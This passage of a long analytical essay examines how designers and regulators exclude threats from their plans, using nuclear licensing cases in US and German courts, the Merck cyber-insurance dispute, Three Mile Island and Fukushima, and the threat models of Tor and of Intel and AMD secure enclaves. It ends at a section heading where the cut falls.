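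The second case concerned Oyster Creek, an old reactor in New Jersey whose owner wanted to run it for another twenty years. The state asked for a study of an aircraft attack. In March 2009 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the request. Ten days later a lawyer for the nuclear industry's trade association sent the ruling to the NRC judges considering a waste repository at Yucca Mountain, as relevant to a similar dispute there (Bauser 2009, *Recent Court of Appeals Decision*).

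The Third Circuit gave two independent grounds for its decision. First, renewing a licence is not a close enough cause of a terrorist attack, because terrorists make their own decisions and the NRC does not control the airspace. Second, the NRC had already considered sabotage and concluded that the damage would be no worse than in a severe accident, whose effects it had studied. New Jersey had offered no evidence against that conclusion.

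The second ground is stronger. If an attack and an accident would release the same radiation, a separate study of the attack would tell the public little more about the consequences, although it might reveal ways to reduce them. The causation argument would exclude risks that planners should consider. A bank does not cause robberies, for example, but anyone deciding where to put its vault should consider them. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), a commentary written shortly after the ruling, called the causation argument "troubling" because the judges had not considered the purpose of the environmental act.

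The 2006 ruling brought the Mothers for Peace less than they had hoped. The NRC reissued its study of the store in 2007 to include terrorism, but continued to leave terrorism out of studies elsewhere in the country, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The group then asked for a closed hearing where it could see the sensitive evidence, but lost in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). Judge Thomas, who had written the 2006 decision and the later dissent about aircraft, also wrote this decision. The 2006 ruling did bind other agencies in the western states. In *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. USDOD*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had to consider a terrorist attack on a site in central San Diego and found that it had done so adequately.

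The Supreme Court has never resolved the disagreement, but in May 2025 it made the Third Circuit's position easier to defend. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the regulator for not studying the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges must defer substantially to agencies on the scope of a study, and that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects.

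*Seven County* does not directly overrule the 2006 decision, because an attack on a reactor would release radiation from the plant the NRC is licensing, not from a separate project. Ninth Circuit panels must normally follow the 2006 decision until a higher authority displaces it. But a new case would probably end differently, since an agency that gives a brief, sensible reason for leaving terrorism out can now expect judges to accept it more readily. The justices also repeated the idea, on which the Third Circuit had relied, that an agency may ignore effects too loosely connected with its decision.

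The NRC is changing its own rules in the same direction. Its July 2026 proposal responds partly to *Seven County*, according to National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Proposed Rule Streamlining Environmental Analysis* (2026). Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that the proposal would limit reviews to impacts within the NRC's authority. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026) adds that the NRC wants to focus on radiological effects it can regulate. Radiation from a damaged reactor would seem to qualify even if terrorists caused the damage, so this limit alone may not settle whether reviews must cover terrorism. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expected a final version in February 2027.

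### The limits of practical reason

The American cases depend mostly on what Congress had authorised, but German courts had to consider whether parliament could authorise a risk at all, because Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect life and health.

In the 1970s a farmer living near Kalkar, West Germany, challenged the permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. A regional court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the act in August 1978. The judges reasoned that if parliament had to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, the state could license hardly any technology, because human knowledge is never complete. They held that it is enough for experts using the latest science to consider serious damage practically impossible. The uncertainty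 beyond this threshold of "practical reason", they said, is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society.

The judges attached demanding conditions to this, though people sometimes quote it as a general permission to leave risks with the public. They held that a decision as momentous as the use of nuclear energy belongs to parliament, which may have to reconsider it if new developments undermine its basis. They also held that precautions must keep up with science. If science shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

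That last condition reverses the American argument about practicality. In *Siegel*, the inability of any reactor to withstand modern weapons helped to excuse the builder. Under the reasoning in Kalkar, if nobody can provide a necessary protection, that counts against building the plant. The two rulings do not contradict each other, since Kalkar dealt mainly with the hazards of the technology and *Siegel* with foreign armies. But they show that a planner's admission that it cannot protect against a threat can support either proceeding without the protection or not proceeding at all.

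In 2003 Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection approved a store for spent nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel. Neighbours challenged the approval, relying on a law that requires operators to provide the necessary protection against interference by third parties. A court in Schleswig dismissed their claim, treating a deliberate plane crash as a residual risk that they had no right to challenge. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed and sent the case back, holding that the duty to protect against attack exists partly for the neighbours' benefit.

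In June 2013 the Schleswig court revoked the permit because the office had not properly investigated what would happen if someone deliberately crashed an Airbus A380 or fired modern anti-tank weapons at the casks. The A380 is much heavier than the aircraft the office had considered. The office had kept parts of its analysis secret for security reasons, but the court did not uphold the permit on that ground. The Federal Administrative Court let the judgment stand in January 2015.

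The judges found that the authority had not done enough work to justify treating the danger as negligible, which is close to what Judge Thomas had said about the NRC. They did not find that an attack would succeed. The ruling had little immediate effect because there was nowhere better to take the casks, which stayed where they were under an order from the state's nuclear regulator. In 2021 parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to confirm that the authorities have primary responsibility for judging attack scenarios and that courts should review those judgments only within limits. Neighbours can still sue, but another ruling like Brunsbüttel is now less likely.

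### How plainly an exclusion must be worded

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It disabled tens of thousands of computers at Merck, an American drug maker, which estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion. The US government blamed the Russian military. Merck's property insurance covered all risks except those its policies excluded. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

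A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in May 2023. Courts there read exclusions narrowly, and the insurers had to show that theirs clearly applied. The judges found that the exclusion's words, read together and in light of their history, referred to military action. The exclusion therefore did not cover an attack that reached a drug company through commercial accounting software, even if a government was behind it. The insurers had known for years that governments carry out cyberattacks and could have written an exclusion that mentioned them. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

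Lloyd's of London, the largest marketplace for specialist insurance, had already told its members to explicitly exclude state-backed cyberattacks from their standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023. Customers who dislike the new wording can compare prices, buy other cover or improve their defences.

*Merck* is a contract case, so its rule does not transfer directly to public safety. Merck signed its policy and had brokers and lawyers, while people near a reactor sign no contract. But if a large company with that much advice deserves a clear warning about what its insurance excludes, the public arguably should not have to infer an exclusion from the definitions in a technical plan.

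### Lawful is not the same as acceptable

Courts are most likely to uphold an exclusion when a legislature has given someone authority to make it, another body is answerable for the excluded danger, the decision-maker gives reasons that address the contrary evidence, and the people affected could have known about the exclusion. Judges examine authority closely. The Brunsbüttel judges also examined the reasons closely, whereas the majority in *Public Citizen* accepted studies it had not seen. Judges are usually least strict about whether another body covers the excluded danger, and in *Siegel* it was enough that the country had armed forces.

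A private AI developer may struggle to meet even the first condition. The Atomic Energy Commission acted in public under a statute, and two parties could argue about what Congress had meant, whereas an AI company that leaves state attackers out of its safety commitments makes that choice itself.

An exclusion that meets all four conditions may still lack legitimacy, because judges mainly decide whether an authority stayed within its powers, and not usually whether the people exposed have good reason to accept the result. Some philosophers hold that a lawful procedure alone does not give people that reason. Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that people whom others put at risk have a claim to give or withhold informed consent, and to be compensated if they are harmed. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from the view that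 everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to danger by other people's actions, although other considerations can override it. On either view, a small probability of harm is not enough to justify imposing a risk on somebody.

Siegel had not agreed to live near a reactor that nobody had designed to survive a bombing, and he could not count on compensation if it were bombed. In 1957 Congress had set up a system of insurance and government indemnity for people harmed by nuclear accidents, but, as a footnote to the Siegel opinion records, the system excluded claims arising from an act of war.

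The usual reply is that strictly requiring consent would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver puts strangers at some risk, and if each stranger had a veto, nobody could drive. Hansson accepts this and proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. I may endanger you slightly by driving because you may do the same to me, and we both gain from roads. The judges in the Kalkar case reasoned similarly when they described residual risk as a burden for all citizens, who also share the benefits of technology and elect the parliament that permits it.

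This reply answers the demand for individual consent but leaves much of the demand for fairness and compensation unanswered. People who live beside a reactor bear more of the risk than people far away who use the same electricity, and those across a border may bear it without having a vote. These inequalities don't require abandoning the plant. Without needing engineers to be able to stop a bomber, the authorities could pay for evacuation planning, offer neighbours cheaper power, or extend public compensation to acts of war.

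## What happened when reactors met accidents they were not designed for

The court cases about reactors dealt mostly with attacks by enemies and terrorists, but designers also exclude some accidents. A plant must withstand a set of design-basis accidents without endangering the public. Anything more severe or less likely is a beyond-design-basis accident. Several of these have happened, so there is evidence of how the exclusion has worked in practice.

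### How designers choose the accidents

Designers begin by listing initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a failed pump. *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a Canadian teaching chapter co-written by the engineer V. G. Snell, uses a car to illustrate two ways of finding them. Working from the top down, an engineer starts with a dead driver and asks what could directly cause the death, such as a collision or a fire. She then looks for the causes of those causes until she reaches basic failures, such as headlights that go out at night. Working from the bottom up, she asks what happens if each component fails, and if its backup fails too.

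Next, designers sort the events by expected frequency and set a cut-off. Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, gives typical bands. Events expected more than once in 100 years at a given reactor are ordinary disturbances, those expected between once in 100 and once in 100,000 years are design-basis accidents, and rarer ones are beyond the design basis. In the car example, a collision is a design-basis accident, so cars have seat belts, but driving into a lake is beyond the design basis.

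Finally, designers have to show that the plant would survive everything above the cut-off. They use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as one additional safety component failing at the worst moment.

This procedure depends on judgement at every step. The teaching chapter warns that no method of listing accidents is "guaranteed to be complete". The frequencies of events that have never happened are also uncertain. Very few reactors could survive a sudden rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core, so engineers try to show that ruptures are extremely rare. Some analyses put the frequency below one in a million per year, and others as low as one in 100 million. Experience cannot confirm such numbers, and the chapter concludes that one can say only that the frequency is "low enough". Designers of a small Russian heating reactor put a second vessel around the first, but this would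 be too expensive for a large power reactor, so cost is part of the reason that designs exclude vessel rupture.

The way an analyst groups events also affects which ones fall below the cut-off. Suppose a certain kind of pipe breaks once in 20,000 years. If the analyst treats breaks in ten different rooms as ten separate events, each happens once in 200,000 years and they all fall below the cut-off.

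The calculations may also assume that failures are independent. In 1959 the Canadian engineer Ernest Siddall proposed that a reactor should lose its coolant no more than once in 50 years, and that its shutdown system should fail no more than once in 500 attempts. Multiplying these gives a combined failure at most once in 25,000 years, but only if whatever causes the coolant loss does not also disable the shutdown system, as an earthquake or flood could.

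### The accident nobody had to discuss

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission had too little experience to set general standards, so it judged each reactor separately. The chairman of its safety advisers told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment" (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). The Commission also had a duty to promote nuclear power, and one commissioner said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started.

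The Commission came to rely on the idea of a maximum credible accident, the worst it considered believable. For water-cooled reactors, this was usually a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. Designers had to show that the containment, the strong building around the reactor, would keep nearly all the radioactive material inside. But in the mid-1960s, the Commission's advisers realised that if emergency cooling failed in one of the new, larger reactors, the molten core might breach the containment. The Commission demanded better emergency cooling but did not require a containment that could hold a molten core. It left such an accident outside the design because it did not consider a cooling failure credible.

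In 1971 the Commission sorted accidents into nine classes for use in environmental reviews. Class 9 covered successive failures more severe than those in the design basis. Although the Commission conceded that the consequences "could be severe", it said applicants need not discuss such failures because they were so improbable. It published both the exclusion and the reason, but nobody had yet calculated the probability. People living near a proposed plant would find nothing about its worst possible accident in its environmental review.

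The Commission had a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work out the missing probabilities. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used diagrams called event trees and fault trees to follow each initiating event through every combination of working and failed equipment. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. It also estimated that, across 100 reactors, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people was about the same as the chance of a meteor strike killing that many.

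The comparison with meteors drew most of the attention, but the study also found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that licensing had focused on. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC, the Commission's successor, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

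### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. As Liu describes, they also misread the water level and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

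None of these failures was remarkable, and the plant had the equipment to cope with a stuck valve. But the operators turned that equipment down because their training and instruments led them to believe the reactor had too much water. The designers had pessimistically assumed that one extra component would fail, but they had not allowed for people misunderstanding what was happening and switching off the equipment they needed.

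By then American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the *Reactor Safety Study* was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5%. The accident gave people good reason to doubt the estimate, though a single accident can't refute it, especially since the study had examined two plants of other designs.

A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the warning never reached the operators there. It also criticised the industry and the NRC for concentrating on large pipe breaks and assuming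 that smaller problems would resolve themselves.

The containment held when hydrogen burned inside it, and the pressure stayed within its design limit. Liu reports that the radiation doses to local residents were below natural background levels. A building designed for a large pipe break had protected people from an accident that was not among the design-basis accidents. This is the best argument for design-basis accidents, since they need not include every danger if the protection they require also works against many others.

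In 1980 the NRC dropped the Class 9 exclusion and told its staff to consider meltdowns in environmental reviews. Today it often covers many plants with one generic analysis. A federal appeals court upheld this practice for licence renewals in July 2026, according to Patel (2026) in *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*.

The NRC also required plans for protecting people within about ten miles of each plant. A federal task force had chosen that distance based partly on the meltdowns analyzed in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Reactors still did not have to withstand these accidents, but the authorities now had to prepare for them.

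### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded it less than an hour later. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had revised its estimate of the highest wave several times. Liu gives the original design height as 4 metres, but Japan's official inquiries give 3.1 metres.

| Year | Basis of the figure | Height in metres |
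|---|---|---|
| 1966 | First permit, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's civil engineers | 5.7 |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation, based on a government earthquake assessment | up to 15.7 |
| 2009 | Official design height, revised with newer seabed data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The tsunami | about 14 |

The ground around the four worst-affected reactors was only 10 metres above sea level. Water flooded the basements that held most of the emergency generators and electrical switchboards. Without power, operators could not keep the fuel cool. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them.

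The 2008 figure came from a 2002 government assessment that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In July 2008 TEPCO's managers decided not to start work on defences and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method instead. The company told its regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. A separate government inquiry found that neither TEPCO nor the regulator had prepared properly for a severe accident or for several reactors failing at once. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency identified a widespread belief in Japan that its nuclear plants were too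 safe to have an accident of this size.

Other plants on the same coast also had limits to what they were designed to withstand. The founders of the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, had built it nearly 15 metres above sea level, partly because one executive insisted on allowing for a tsunami like the one in 869. A wave of about 13 metres reached the plant, and its reactors shut down safely. At Tokai, south of Fukushima, the owner had raised the wall around the seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published new estimates. The wave there was over 5 metres high, and the plant lost only one of its three emergency generators.

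These cases suggest, though not conclusively, that the main fault was TEPCO's failure to move the boundary when it had reason to. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, because defences based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. That estimate had put the highest water at the southern end of the site, but the real tsunami was larger and also came over the eastern side. One judge dissented, arguing that the authorities could also have required watertight buildings. Criminal courts acquitted TEPCO's former executives, and the last acquittals became final in 2025.

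Liu classes Fukushima as an unforeseen event but also argues that historical records would have justified designing for a wave of 29.5 metres. This figure is the average height of past tsunamis plus one standard deviation, which is too simple because it does not show how often such a wave would reach the site. Several of the highest waves on record struck narrow bays much farther north, where the shape of the coast makes waves higher. Still, the historical record contains so many large tsunamis that it is hard to call one unforeseeable.

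Another fault was that Japan required very little protection against accidents beyond the design boundary. Under official safety guidance from 1990, designers did not need to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect someone to restore it. Measures against severe accidents were largely voluntary. The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design, by about a fifth, but the reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. The parliamentary commission did not rule out some earthquake damage at Unit 1. Buildings often have some strength to spare, whereas a generator in a basement may work perfectly until the room floods. Engineers call this sudden failure a cliff edge, and near one a small error in estimating the hazard can have very large consequences.

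At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 12 kilometres away, the tsunami knocked out most of the cooling, but one outside power line survived. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand, brought in replacement motors and restored cooling before any core melted. Their response went beyond what the plant was designed for, and luck and the surviving power line helped it work.

### Planning for what the design leaves out

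American companies responded to Fukushima by buying portable pumps, generators and hoses, an approach they call FLEX. They keep equipment at each plant and more at two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can send it within about a day. A portable pump helps whether cooling failed because of a flood, an earthquake or something nobody foresaw, so planners do not need to predict the cause.

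The NRC ordered plants to take such measures in 2012 and made the orders a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155, in its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The rule requires each plant to assume that a natural disaster has cut off all alternating-current power and the normal means of removing heat (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*). The owner must have a strategy for keeping the reactor and the spent fuel cool and the containment intact, using outside help if necessary. The owner must also have strategies for fires or explosions that destroy large areas of the plant, whatever causes them. Owners must train their staff and be able to monitor the water level in the spent-fuel pools remotely.

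The rule requires owners to protect the FLEX equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's original design. If a plant's design allows for a five-metre flood, the owner may keep its emergency pumps where a six-metre flood would ruin them. NRC staff had proposed protecting the equipment against newer estimates of floods and earthquakes, but the commissioners voted three to two in 2019 to remove this requirement. The majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant, and many owners had already taken them into account. Still, the general rule repeats part of the mistake at Fukushima, because it lets the plant and its backup rely on the same old estimate of the hazard.

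The rule was still in force in July 2026 and, unlike the rule on aircraft crashes, had no expiry date. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal from the same month, does not repeal it. The proposal would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in the NRC's general regulations for the first time, and draft guidance would set frequency thresholds for each. Total power failures and other events with their own rules would be treated as they are now, but designers could exclude some other events entirely if they determined them to be "non-credible". The definitions would be compulsory only for future applications, though existing plants could adopt them voluntarily. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

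Explicit thresholds could make exclusions easier to check than they were in the 1950s, when they rested on "competent judgment". They could also give false confidence in numbers that nobody can measure, and past judgments about which accidents are "credible" have a poor record. Related NRC draft guidance is more careful, in that equipment must withstand rarer hazards if its failure would do more damage.

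Regulators' ability to change which accidents a plant must be designed for matters as much as the initial choice. Another proposal would change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). If the change makes it harder to impose them, the NRC could have more difficulty responding to a new flood estimate. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many changes on safety and public confidence.

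### Plans that promise too much

An emergency plan that nobody can carry out may leave people worse informed than openly saying that the design does not cover an accident. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that organisations write them partly to persuade others, and sometimes themselves, that they can control disasters that nobody has the experience or means to control.

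One of Clarke's main examples is the oil-spill plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the terminal there, was responsible for responding first to a spill. In its plan, Alyeska included a spill of 200,000 barrels, which it considered very unlikely, and proposed to recover about half of the oil from the water. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later found that crews seldom recover more than 10–15% of a large spill at sea.

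In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled more than 250,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska had promised in its plan to have equipment at the scene within about five hours, but its response barge was under repair, with its equipment unloaded, and took more than twelve hours to arrive. A storm a few days later spread the oil too far to contain.

A better-prepared crew would have recovered more oil, but nobody could have carried out the plan as written. If Alyeska had admitted that it could not clean up a spill of that size, fishermen and officials would have had a stronger case for preventing one, for example with double-hulled tankers and tug escorts. Congress required both in 1990, after the spill. The plan had treated an uncontrollable event as controllable, which made prevention seem less urgent.

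Clarke also examined the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island. The county government concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part, so the company proposed that its own employees direct traffic. The plant never entered commercial operation. Evacuation is sometimes realistic, and local governments cooperate at most American plants. But at Fukushima the authorities had planned for an emergency within about 10 kilometres of the plant and had to evacuate people within 20. The parliamentary commission reported that about 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during the evacuation or soon afterwards.

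Leaving an accident out of a reactor's design is therefore acceptable only if the emergency plan would work. FLEX, the American nuclear industry's plan for portable backup equipment, does better than Alyeska's oil spill plan because the pumps exist and their capacity is known. However, the federal rule requires training but does not mention drills, and no American plant has yet needed FLEX to survive a disaster like Fukushima. Unannounced exercises, with roads blocked and some equipment missing, would be stronger evidence than the written plan that FLEX would work.

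### How much a few accidents can prove

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three famous meltdown accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times the rate estimated in the *Reactor Safety Study*. But with only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly be between one per 1,700 reactor-years and one per 23,000, a range that just includes the study's estimate. The three plants also had very different designs, and the study had covered only American reactors.

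The cases are also a biased sample. Investigators study the excluded threats that led to disaster and rarely look at the thousands that never caused an accident. Afterward they can look for the one correct warning, but the managers who received it may have had many others that came to nothing. Comparing Fukushima Daiichi with Onagawa and Tokai is more informative because the same earthquake hit all three plants, though their sites and the waves that reached them differed.

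Reactor accidents are also a limited guide to deliberate harm, because estimates of how often something has happened are much less useful against someone who can read the plan.

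## How computer security handles attackers it does not defend against

Security engineers assume that attackers will read their plans. They still publish which attackers a system does not try to stop, partly because users need to know and partly because attackers would find out anyway. Such exclusions are routine, like the conditions attached to a security proof, and most draw no complaint. Security experts still respect the anonymity software Tor despite its very large exclusion. Intel and AMD have been criticised for excluding physical attacks on their most secure chips. Apple has built a defence against spies, though some experts thought resisting them was pointless.

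### Tor and the observer at both ends

Tor hides who is talking to whom on the Internet. A user's computer picks three relays from the thousands that volunteers run, wraps its data in three layers of encryption and sends it through them in turn. The operator of the first relay, called the guard, can see the user's address but not which website she is visiting, while the operator of the last, called the exit, can see the website but not her address.

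Encryption hides what data contains, but not when it travels or how much there is. Suppose someone opens a web page through Tor and the data arrives in uneven bursts. Tor passes data along as quickly as it can, so the bursts leaving the website look much like the bursts reaching the user a fraction of a second later. An organisation that watches both connections can match the two patterns without decrypting anything.

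Even a crude match between a message sent through Tor and a person's Tor use can be enough to identify the sender. In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed a bomb threat through Tor to avoid an exam. The FBI saw that the email had come from Tor, and the university's records showed that he had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours before. He confessed when agents questioned him.

One known defence is for relays to hold data back and release it in shuffled batches, as some anonymous email systems do, but few people would wait an hour for a web page. Another is for users to send dummy data constantly so that an observer never sees a burst, but this would use up much of the bandwidth that volunteers donate. A slow network would also attract fewer users, so each user would have fewer others to hide among.

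Tor's designers, Roger Dingledine, Nick Mathewson and Paul Syverson, wrote in the 2004 paper that introduced it that Tor does not protect against someone who can watch the whole network and does not fully solve the problem of matching traffic at both ends. They said they would reconsider this choice if there were a proven and convenient defence that worked against a realistic attacker. For years the project's overview for ordinary users carried a similar warning about timing attacks.

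### What the original exclusion missed

Once Tor's designers had ruled the all-seeing observer out of scope, they could calculate how well Tor protects people from a weaker one. The Tor developer Mike Perry sets out the calculation in proposal 344, *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023). If users choose their relays at random, an attacker who observes a fraction c/n of the network's entrances and exits sees both ends of only (c/n)² of the traffic. An attacker who observes a tenth of the network would therefore identify the users behind 1% of the traffic.

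Perry argues that this estimate holds only if the attacker cannot influence which relays people use, and that the original scope was too narrow in three areas.

The most serious attack is secret signalling between relays. If a malicious guard and a malicious exit can recognise each other before the user sends anything, they can drop every connection that does not pass through both of them. The user's software keeps trying until a connection works, and she may notice only a delay. The attacker with a tenth of the network then sees both ends of about 10% of the traffic instead of 1%. If he also controls the user's Internet connection and blocks all the honest guards, he can see everything she does. Perry writes that Tor is then less secure than an ordinary VPN, which forwards a customer's traffic through a single server.

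Attackers can also manipulate Tor's behaviour, for example by making a user's software open new connections or change guards. This creates traffic they can recognise even when the user is idle. Finally, they can combine their own observations with other data, such as network operators' connection records, to approximate the global view that Tor's designers excluded from their threat model.

Perry traces the problem to an assumption that an observer at both ends always matches traffic perfectly. If that were true, there would be little point in defending against such attacks. In practice, some attacks are instant and silent, while others need a lot of data and still make mistakes. Suppose an observer wants to find one user's connection among 100,000. If his method wrongly flags one in 1,000, he gets about 100 false matches along with the true one. A defence that only makes matching less accurate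 can therefore be very useful, but the original threat model gave developers little reason to build one.

According to Perry, every significant attack on the Tor protocol in two decades belongs to one of these three areas. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used one kind of secret signal on the live network and helped the FBI identify users. Another researcher had presented the most severe kind in 2009, but Tor's developers did not announce a new encryption scheme to stop it until 2025. The exclusion made this work easier to postpone, though it was probably not the only cause of the delay, because redesigning encryption for a live network is slow.

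Perry wants all three areas to count when the project sets priorities and allocates funding, but that does not guarantee a fix. A Tor user's software tries at most 60 guards, and an attacker who runs 1% of guard capacity has a better than 45% chance of running at least one of them. With 5% of capacity, the chance is above 95%. The proposal lists changes that would make it harder for an attacker to force users onto his guards, but developers have not implemented them and nobody has explicitly funded them. The proposal still had the status "Open" in November 2026.

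Perry does not promise protection against an observer who can see everything. He also excludes flaws in the programs people use with Tor, but he points to separate threat models for the main ones, Tor Browser and two related products. He leaves out most general software bugs too, but says the developers will still fix them. Readers can therefore tell which problems nobody is working on and which are handled elsewhere.

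The Tor Project is less clear with newcomers. Its public list of attackers, *Threat Model*, includes Internet providers, malicious relays and people who try to sabotage the project, but not the global observer. The list's introduction describes the documentation as "incomplete and a work-in-progress". Kevin Gallagher, Sameer Patil and Nasir Memon interviewed Tor users for a study published in 2017 and found that non-experts tended to treat Tor as a black box and understood the threats much less well than experts did.

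### Chips that should keep secrets from their owners

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider not to look at its data. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), are supposed to remove much of that need. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that the customer's program is running inside a genuine enclave. The security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

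In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on these enclaves, all of which require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Researchers | Reported cost of equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | $50 | Intel and AMD enclaves with an older type of memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | up to $1,000 | Intel enclaves with an older type of memory |
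| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and an independent researcher | under $1,000 | The latest Intel and AMD enclaves, and attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |

SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that Battering RAM worked on fully patched systems and that no software update can prevent it. Its discoverers thought the attacker might be a rogue cloud employee, a data-centre technician, the police, or someone who tampers with parts during manufacture or shipping. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells test equipment, puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

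The TEE.fail attack also undermined attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers obtained signing keys from Intel machines that the official checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then forge attestations, and even make an AI program appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it had none. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this sort of attack at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple tools.

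AMD and Intel did not dispute the results. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025), AMD said that it planned no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it had given the same answer to an earlier report. *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) states that the research did not change Intel's own "out of scope" statement.

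### The case for the chip makers

AMD and Intel had disclosed the exclusion years earlier, and it was normal in their industry. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the standard attacker as someone who controls all the software on a machine, including the operating system, with hardware attacks out of scope. Such an attacker is still powerful, and could be a criminal who broke into a cloud provider's network from another continent and never touched a machine.

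Chip makers also act on threats they do claim to defend against. AMD reports in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* that it released fixes after researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages a cloud provider's virtual machines, might interfere with a protected customer.

Physical protection is expensive, and someone else may be better placed to provide it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that invasive attacks require a different and much costlier defence, which the company hosting the hardware generally supplies. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's article, similarly wrote that full protection would need the anti-tamper mechanisms found in specialised security modules, but that enclaves are still valuable against malicious software.

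The makers also faced a technical trade-off. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Server customers wanted up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, and nobody could encrypt that much memory as strongly without a large loss of speed.

### What the customers thought they were buying

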